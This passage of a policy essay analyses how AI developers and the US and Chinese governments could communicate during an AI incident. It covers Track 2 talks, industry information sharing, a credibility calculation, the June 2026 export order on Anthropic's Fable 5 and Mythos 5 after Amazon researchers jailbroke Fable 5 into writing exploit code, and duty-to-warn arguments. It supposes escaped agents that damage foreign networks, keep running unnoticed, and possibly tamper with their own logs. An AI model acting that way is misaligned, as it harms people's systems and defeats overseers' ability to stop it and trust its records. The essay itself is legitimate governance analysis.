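These talks were secret but not fully independent of governments. The organisers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand. The large Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese experts* (2024). American and Canadian companies were therefore mostly talking to Chinese academics and officials, and Beijing could have stopped the meetings as easily as it stopped answering the Pentagon. Still, people who have met twice in Geneva can contact each other directly. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, of 12 such unofficial dialogues between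 China and the West.

The US government can close a technical channel too. FIRST, an international forum where security teams share information about attacks and flaws, suspended the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, a few months after the US government put Huawei on its trade blacklist. FIRST understood American export rules to require the suspension. Huawei's equipment ran in networks worldwide, so excluding its security team could also hurt people outside the dispute. A backup channel that depends on how lawyers read such rules could fail at the same time as the hotline.

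Satellite operators have more practice than AI developers at communicating across borders. When two satellites may collide, their owners can agree on which one should move, and several large commercial operators founded an association in 2009 to share data on their orbits. This arrangement depends on the people and equipment at each end. In 2019 the European Space Agency and SpaceX had been exchanging emails about a possible collision when the estimated risk rose. The agency moved its own satellite, and SpaceX said that a fault in its paging system had kept the person on duty from seeing the later messages.

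The United States and China have had a harder time establishing even who contacted whom. In December 2021, China complained to the UN that its space station had been forced to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites twice that year. The US government replied that it knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX or any other American organisation about the incidents beforehand. China's Foreign Ministry answered that its officials had emailed the American side several times and received no reply. A published contact point and a routine monthly test message would have prevented most of that argument.

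The satellite operators also have an easier subject to discuss. Both sides can track the objects, and they mainly need to settle which one moves. After an AI incident, a foreign government may have no way to observe the model and will want to know why it acted as it did.

### Contact between companies in two countries

During the July incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their records and worked out what had happened within a few days of getting in touch. If the victim had been a Chinese company, OpenAI's staff might have had no one to call.

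The main standing arrangement for such contact is the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in 2025, which was not designed for a live emergency. Members may share three kinds of information: flaws in a model, such as ways around its safeguards; threats, such as an attempt to break in and steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes improving their incident response plans. The agreement, as the Forum describes it, does not require a member whose agents escape to call another member.

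Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the arrangement works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said the details of the arrangement's implementation and use were unclear. Six months later, the Forum wrote that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gave no example. It may have good reason to keep the details private, since a flaw that one member reports may still be exploitable in another member's model.

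The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are outside the exchange, as are some Western ones, including xAI and France's Mistral. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier AI companies and explore sharing information with governments. It has not said whether a Chinese company could join.

People from the two industries do meet. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, gave a talk on model testing at a Chinese event during the World AI Conference (*Concordia AI holds the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum*). In 2025 he shared a panel at a UN summit with Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive (Acosta, *Governing advanced AI in practice*). Singer saw an approaching international summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety and security measures (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms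 Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025).

Sharing flaws between American and Chinese companies looks harder now. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, describes the mistrust that followed the release of Kimi K3, a downloadable model from Moonshot AI that nearly matched the best American models. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. An American company's lawyers will hesitate to let engineers share a flaw with a firm that the Treasury might soon sanction, or that they suspect of copying the company's model.

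A narrower exchange might still be possible. In an emergency, two companies could help each other a good deal by sharing only the addresses of infected servers, a way to recognise the malicious files and advice on removing them, none of which would help anyone build a model. Companies could also repair common software together. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of US–China talks to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was small and drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, but its members had watched many such talks fail. Software engineers in both countries also have experience with this kind of work. For example, an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw to an American foundation.

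### Would Beijing believe a company?

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS has warned that people could misread malfunctioning AI systems as deliberate attacks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A government correcting such a mistake would need to be believed, and a calculation with invented numbers can help estimate how much a company's evidence would add to its credibility.

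Suppose an American company's agents have damaged a network in Shanghai. Chinese officials initially assign a probability of 0.5 each to an accident and an attack. Washington then tells them it was an accident. The chance that Washington would say this is 0.95 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false, because Washington would probably lie about an attack.

To update their estimate, the officials multiply each starting probability by the chance of receiving the message under that explanation. This gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for an accident and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for an attack. The updated probability of an accident is 0.475 ÷ 0.875, or 54%. This is only four percentage points higher than before, because a guilty government would have been almost as likely to send the message as an innocent one.

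Now the company supplies logs that seem to confirm an accident. Suppose the chance of receiving such logs is 0.8 after a real accident and only 0.2 after an attack, because a company outside the government's control would rarely help to disguise one. The weight for an accident is then 0.475 × 0.8 = 0.38 and the weight for an attack is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the probability of an accident rises to 83%. But if the government can dictate what the company provides, the chance of receiving such logs after an attack might be 0.7. The weight for an attack is then 0.28, and the probability of an accident is only 58%.

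The table adds a more suspicious receiver, who initially thinks an attack is three times as likely as an accident. It also adds the case in which the officials expect logs from an independent company but receive none.

| What the receiver has | Chance of an accident, starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Government's message only | 54% | 28% |
| Message and independent company evidence | 83% | 61% |
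| Message and evidence the government can dictate | 58% | 31% |
| Message, but no sign of the expected independent evidence | 23% | 9% |

The last row is a reason for caution about any direct line. Once Beijing expects to hear from Calder, silence looks like guilt, even if Calder's lawyers are only debating the wording of a sentence. A government might therefore do worse by promising direct contact with its companies and failing to deliver it than by never promising it.

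The calculation also requires the message and the logs to be independent evidence. If US officials based their message on the same logs, and an agent had tampered with them, Chinese officials would be counting the same false evidence twice.

The value of a direct line depends on whether the rival government thinks the company is independent. A private phone number does not prove independence, because Washington could have written an American company's message before the call. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect this, since they know that American developers sell to the Pentagon and let the government test their models. Washington would be at least as sceptical of a Chinese developer, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

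Evidence is worth more if the receiver can check it. If Calder's logs record the minute at which an agent installed a program on the server in Hangzhou, Chinese technicians can look for the same minute on the server's own disk. That evidence is just as good with an American official listening, so a three-way call can provide much of the gain in credibility. A match would show that Calder's agents did the damage, but it would not answer the most important question, which is whether an intelligence agency had asked for it. The instructions for the test and the agents' reasoning are on Calder's machines, and Chinese technicians have nothing of their own to compare them with.

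An outside evaluator could review those records for both sides, as METR and Redwood Research did for the public after the July attack. But that review took weeks, and Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit. During the first day, officials in either capital would have to act with less certainty than they would like.

### Leaks, sales pitches and private foreign policy

A chief executive cannot promise Beijing that the US government will hold back its own response, and most supporters of a company role would say they are not asking for that. Kimmel's formula leaves decisions with governments, and an engineer would only describe what the software was doing. In practice, though, a statement of fact can sound like a promise, as "We have stopped every agent" does. OpenAI could have said nearly that on 23 July, six days before it shut down a version it had overlooked. If Washington had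 meanwhile told Beijing that it was still checking, Beijing would have had two different American answers. Sending both governments the same timestamped text would reduce this risk, but it would not control what people say on the phone.

An engineer on the phone may also say too much. Someone eager to help could explain how an unreleased model works, or mention a flaw that the NSA wanted to keep quiet. Chinese technicians would also give away information if they asked about one server before the others, because that would show which one they care about. A written list of permitted subjects would help, and an official on the call could enforce it. That is an advantage over an independent line, where the engineer would have to decide alone what to say.

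A foreign government could also use the line to manipulate the company. It might invent an incident and ask how the model's safeguards work, claiming to need the information to stop the incident. A criminal who could convincingly imitate an official's voice could try the same thing. Named contacts and a way to confirm each caller's identity would stop the criminal, but not a real official who was lying. Someone with intelligence training might notice the lie on a line between governments, but a company's duty engineer probably would not.

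Commercial motives are harder to screen out. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that his company's researchers had got Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, to give restricted information about cyberattacks. The administration then cut off foreign access to the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so it had reasons both to protect the model and to see it restricted. American officials at least knew the people involved, whereas a Chinese ministry that received a warning from one American company about another's model would have much less information for judging the motives behind it.

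Companies may also present a commercial interest as a safety measure. Roytburg points out that the extensive testing and verification that Altman and Amodei recommended to the Security Council would be easiest for a few well-funded firms, and both men's companies sell closed models. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. He also has a commercial interest, since his company hosts open models. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

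The usual reply is that governments also have commercial motives. The US–China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations, and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who runs the talks, has also floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Beijing has little reason to think that a message from him would be free of economic interest. An engineer who reports only server addresses might have less opportunity to promote commercial interests than a Treasury official.

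The objection with the most recent supporting evidence is that a direct line would let a company conduct its own foreign policy. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems against attacks that Mythos had made possible. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but no Chinese institutions.

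That decision determined whose hospitals and banks could repair their systems first, and a company announced it. There were strong reasons to leave China out, because a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. Triolo considers giving Chinese institutions access "politically radioactive" in Washington, so the US government would very likely have made the same choice. But people in many countries use the flawed software, and attackers can use an unrepaired server in Shanghai to attack systems in Texas. A narrow technical contact could have told the owners of Chinese servers how to protect them without giving anyone the model.

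A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to the company's Mythos model at a closed Track 2 meeting that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. Anthropic refused, and MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to Amodei himself. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

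The episode is fairly reassuring for supporters of direct contact. A Chinese representative asked for more than an American company could safely grant, Anthropic refused, and the White House heard about it. Critics could answer that the meeting gave Beijing a way to approach Anthropic without going through Washington. National Security Council officials were alarmed when they learned of the exchange, even though Anthropic had refused.

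## What happens when a company and its home government disagree

At the Singapore meeting, Anthropic and the White House wanted the same outcome, because neither intended to give China access to Mythos. In an emergency, however, a developer and its home government may want opposite things, and each has some power to obstruct the other.

### Warnings, secrets and disputed facts

Suppose Calder wants to warn Beijing about the infected servers, and US officials want it to stay silent because an intelligence agency is watching one of the servers. The officials could ask a court for an injunction, but American courts are very reluctant to stop anyone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers keep printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said this would harm national security. Technical detail gets less protection. In 1979 a judge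 barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case only after a newspaper published similar material.

Officials can also put pressure on Calder without a court order. They can remind its lawyers of the export rules, or its executives of its government contracts. Calder can obey, go to court (which would probably take longer than the emergency), or publish and accept the consequences. If it obeys, Beijing won't know about the programs until Chinese technicians find them, and it may learn later that an American company and its government both knew. If Calder publishes against Washington's wishes, Beijing gets the facts sooner and might trust them more.

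Suppose Washington wants to notify Beijing, but Calder wants secrecy because a notice would reveal an unreleased model to its competitors. The government can pass on much of what it already knows, although a federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Getting more information from the company is harder. Prosecutors investigating a crime can demand logs with a warrant or subpoena, but CAISI can only ask. Calder could resist most effectively by answering slowly and saying little. Beijing would then receive a prompt but incomplete notice, and would probably blame Washington for the gaps.

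The company and the government may also disagree about what happened. Calder might think it has stopped every agent while CAISI thinks some are still running. The government controls its own notice, but Calder can publish a different account, and Beijing would then have two American versions to choose from. It would be better for the government to include both views in its notice and identify who holds each.

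In June 2026 a dispute about facts ended in an order to cut off foreign users.

### The June 2026 export control order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the administration.

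By Friday, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was on tense calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The two sides disagree about these calls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official claimed the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

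At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

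David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought the technique came close to giving users a working cyber weapon. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business reported that the administration had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new executive order on AI. Officials may have taken the company's resistance especially badly for that reason.

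Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It also denied having refused to fix anything, through the source close to the company. The two accounts are partly compatible if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model within 90 minutes but was willing to repair it.

The published evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. Anthropic reran the Amazon test and found that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". But the rerun was Anthropic's own, and the government has not published its evidence.

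The legal basis for the order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

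Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce cited a rule on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the department applied the military intelligence rule to citizens of every country. The larger question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. Fable's users receive answers but not its weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

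The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that some answers might be controlled technology, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools. He considers the legal framework plausible but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

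Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal start-up Legion, challenged the controls in court on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access, according to SC Media UK. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the court could have decided the case.

**How allied governments found out.** No public account shows that the US government warned its allies first. Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). The letter arrived after 10 p.m. London time and 11 p.m. Brussels time, and some officials in those cities may have learned of the order from Anthropic's public statement.

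The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

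Other leaders drew longer-term conclusions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company, according to Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

The cut-off was also uneven. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of an older Mythos preview, including the security firm Dragos, kept it, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Even parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

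Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). All the partners were American. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models (announcement quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

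Allies' access to the strongest models remained uncertain. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first, although similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and British officials worried about growing protectionism. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. The reason for Anthropic's decision is unconfirmed, so it can't be attributed to Washington.

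### What the order would mean in an emergency

The US government took less than a day to go from tense phone calls to a worldwide shutdown. It evidently had no equally fast procedure for telling the British or the Commission, let alone a rival. If Washington did the same during an AI incident, foreign officials would see a model go offline and have to guess whether it was out of control, someone had stolen it, or its maker had quarrelled with the White House.

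Such an order could also interfere with the response to the incident, for example if a hospital in Frankfurt were using the model to find and remove an intruder's programs. Rozenshtein points out that even a narrow control on the weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problem they were supposed to fix. Chatham House similarly argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. An order meant for emergencies should therefore exempt named incident responders from the start, just as the export rules already exempt some exchanges about software flaws.

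After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give US government partners its reports on misuse before publication and to notify them quickly of serious ways around its safeguards. This promise may affect other countries more than the order did. US officials would then be the first to hear about an espionage campaign like the one in 2025. That should help them prepare a message to the countries affected, but it would also give them time to ask Anthropic not to publish. In describing the promise, Anthropic doesn't say what would happen if they did.

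We can't tell from the June case whether Washington would suppress a warning, because the case concerned a product and no foreign system was under attack. Anthropic told the public about a confidential letter, and its objections to it, on the day the letter arrived, and nobody seems to have tried to prevent this. That is mildly encouraging, but the government had little reason to keep the order secret once millions of users had noticed it. A warning to Beijing about a flaw that the NSA was using would be a much harder test.

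### The Pentagon and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court against the government when the June letter arrived. That dispute began in February 2026, when Amodei refused to let the military use the company's models for "fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The government refused to accept any restrictions. Supporters of the government's position argue that the law should set the limits on military use and that a supplier should not have a veto.

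The Pentagon could not simply order Anthropic to drop its conditions, but it punished the company for keeping them by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. No American company had received the label before. It is somewhat at odds with reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

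Anthropic's legal challenges have had mixed results because the government issued designations under two different laws and the cases went to different courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations.

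On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning raises a problem for emergencies. A general who depends on a model may worry that its developer can change or disable it, but someone has to be able to do so if the model starts attacking hospitals. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week later the government made Anthropic do to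 America's allies what the memorandum was meant to prevent anyone from doing to the United States. For a crisis channel, the practical question is who can approve a shutdown at 3 a.m. If a military version of Heron were behind an incident, Calder might have to get the Pentagon's permission before stopping it, while Beijing waited.

A public dispute like this might make an American company more credible to foreign governments, because a developer that has taken the Pentagon to court is harder to dismiss as its mouthpiece. But according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Chinese analysts see the clash, together with Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security claims once the technology matters enough.

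This case, like the June order, did not involve an attempt to warn another country, but it shows what can happen to a company that defies its government. A company that has fought the Pentagon and lost its newest product for nearly three weeks in the same year will think hard before it ignores a request to keep quiet. The California ruling offers some protection to a company punished for speaking, but a judgment that arrives months later is little help during an emergency.

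### How much room a Chinese developer has

Beijing has many ways to influence a private developer without taking it over. The Cairo Review's list includes Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and access to computing power. A company that resisted could expect tighter licensing and direct instructions long before any state takeover.

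Chinese technology firms have faced serious consequences after disagreements with their government. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although Chinese regulators reportedly had concerns about data security. Within days the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and the following year it fined the company more than 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). Both firms were treated more harshly than Alibaba was in its reported suspension over the Log4j flaw.

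None of these companies was warning a foreign government about an AI model, so their cases are evidence of the risks of displeasing regulators in general. Chinese courts would offer a developer little help. Chinese law lets companies sue many government bodies, but not over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and a government decision about what to tell the US government would very likely count as an act of state.

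Chinese developers have more room to resist quietly on technical grounds. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia chips for training after persistent technical problems. Beijing also has reason to be patient, because it needs these companies' engineers, who could leave or become less productive under heavy control. A developer that wanted to warn Washington might therefore persuade a ministry that silence was impractical, for example because American technicians were about to find the agents anyway.

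American officials would probably not see a dispute between a Chinese company and its government, which may look from outside like a slow reply. Disputes in the United States can be easier to see because they can produce leaks, lawsuits and rival press statements. American officials should be careful about reading too much into a delay from China, since the company and the ministry may still be arguing about what to say.

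### Rules and deadlines

The simplest remedy is for a developer and its home government to agree beforehand on a short list of facts that always go to the affected country, such as which systems the agents have reached and how to stop them. Officials would keep control of everything else. In the case of Calder's warning, the lawyers would not have had to argue about the model's name, because the list would have settled whether to share it.

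Such a list works less well when the two sides dispute the facts. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each technique on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
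- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

The scale would at least have narrowed the argument in June. Anthropic would have scored the Amazon technique low on the first point because weaker models could do the same, and officials would have had to say why they disagreed. But a scale written by developers may understate problems with their products, so CAISI and outside evaluators should help write it. A government should also be able to act on a risk that the scale missed.

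A deadline would help when a government can't decide. Security researchers have used deadlines for years, which means a product's maker can't keep a flaw secret just by failing to answer. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven if attackers are already using it.

American securities rules adopted in 2023 come closer to what a crisis channel needs, because they give the government a way to object. A listed company must disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. After hackers stole call and text records of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers, the Justice Department approved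 two delays in 2024, and the company disclosed the theft that July.

For AI incidents, the deadline for giving notice would have to be measured in hours. In the hypothetical example, officials spent 90 minutes looking for someone who could refuse a request for a day's delay. Under a default rule, the notice would go out after six hours unless a named senior official had signed an objection with a reason and an expiry time. Withholding notice would then require a decision that the official would have to answer for later.

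The State Department should send the notice, since Beijing might read an automatic message from the company as a sign that authority in Washington had broken down. If the department failed to send it, the safe harbour for direct warnings could allow Calder to send the agreed facts itself. The default should not apply when the receiving government is a suspect, as Beijing was in the 2025 espionage case.

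A government under pressure might start objecting to every notice out of caution. The rule would therefore need someone to review the objections.

### A referee, or a takeover

The United States already has judges who settle secret disputes between companies and the government. The FBI can demand certain customer records with a national security letter, which usually forbids the company to tell anyone. Since 2015, a company that objects can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the ban. The company must stay silent in the meantime. A similar arrangement for AI warnings could use judges with security clearances, on a duty roster, and give them two or three hours instead of 30 days.

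A judge could decide whether a danger to Chinese patients outweighed the loss of an intelligence source, at least for a short delay. A judge would be less able to tell whether an agent was still running, so a small panel of technical experts could examine the logs and advise the court. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, so a company might not accept it as neutral. Outside evaluators such as METR would be more independent of the government, though they depend on developers for access. The experts would need to be appointed and on call before the emergency, because appointing a panel could take longer than the incident.

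Beijing would have little reason to trust a secret American court, but it wouldn't have to, because Chinese officials could check the court's notice against their own servers. The court's job would be to get that notice out of Washington.

The most drastic way for a government to end disputes with AI companies is to take control of them. The Cairo Review considers nationalisation unlikely in either the United States or China without an exceptional shock. It expects the United States to proceed in steps, beginning with mandatory reporting and testing, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, and then classified development and a guaranteed share of computing power. Trump has shown interest in government stakes in the leading developers, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization". China already steers its developers more closely,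 so the article argues that it has less need to own them.

Some of these steps would help a crisis channel. Mandatory reporting would get facts to officials sooner, and inspectors inside a developer could check whether an agent was still running without waiting for the company's answer. Full government control would even let an official order an engineer to join a call.

Government control of a developer would make Washington's statements less persuasive, because Chinese officials would give little weight to company evidence that Washington could dictate. A government that runs a developer would also find it harder to deny responsibility under international law for what the developer's agents do. Disagreements would continue inside the organisation, where a court or a journalist would be less likely to hear about them. An engineer who wanted to warn Beijing, for example, would be arguing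 with a superior.

### Who should have the last word

The democratic case for letting the government decide is strong. Voters can remove a president who mishandles China, but they can't remove Calder's chief executive. If a careless warning sets off a confrontation, the whole country bears the consequences. Officials may also know things the company doesn't. For example, the server in Hangzhou may belong to a group preparing an attack, or Beijing may be about to make an unrelated military move.

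Amodei accepts part of this argument. Days before the June order, he wrote that the government should have the power to block a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks. In its response to the order, Anthropic said it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That condition is reasonable, because a government has more democratic authority when it acts under a law that elected representatives have debated than when it sends one company a confidential letter on a Friday evening under rules written for another purpose.

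The opposing argument focuses on the people in danger. A patient in a Shanghai hospital can't vote in American elections, so under the democratic argument she has no say in whether Washington keeps quiet. Calder's own agents are also causing the harm, and in many countries a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous defect has a legal duty to warn the product's users, even when the warning hurts its business.

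American law sometimes requires a warning despite a duty of secrecy. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens to hurt someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may include breaking the patient's confidence. A 2015 directive places a similar duty on US intelligence agencies. If they learn of a specific plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, they must warn the intended victims, including foreigners, or those responsible for protecting them. Exceptions include cases where a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations.

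The US government has applied this duty to warn even to rivals. It privately warned Iran before Islamic State bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman in January 2024. That March it warned Russia that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts. President Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. The directive applies only to government agencies and only to deliberate violence. Still, it would be strange for the United States to warn Russia about a terrorist plot but forbid an American company to tell China that the company's software was shutting down ventilators.

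Neither argument settles every case. The government has the stronger claim when the message would accuse someone, make a promise or reveal how a model works, because mistakes in such messages can cause a conflict and the company has only some of the relevant information. The duty to warn is strongest when Calder knows who is in danger, the harm is serious and imminent, and the message says little more than which systems are affected and how to disconnect them. Even then, a government should be able to hold the warning for a few hours if a senior official signs for the delay. If the official still refuses after those hours and people are likely to die, Calder would be morally justified in sending those few facts, although without a safe harbour or a referee's approval it might have to defend the decision in court.
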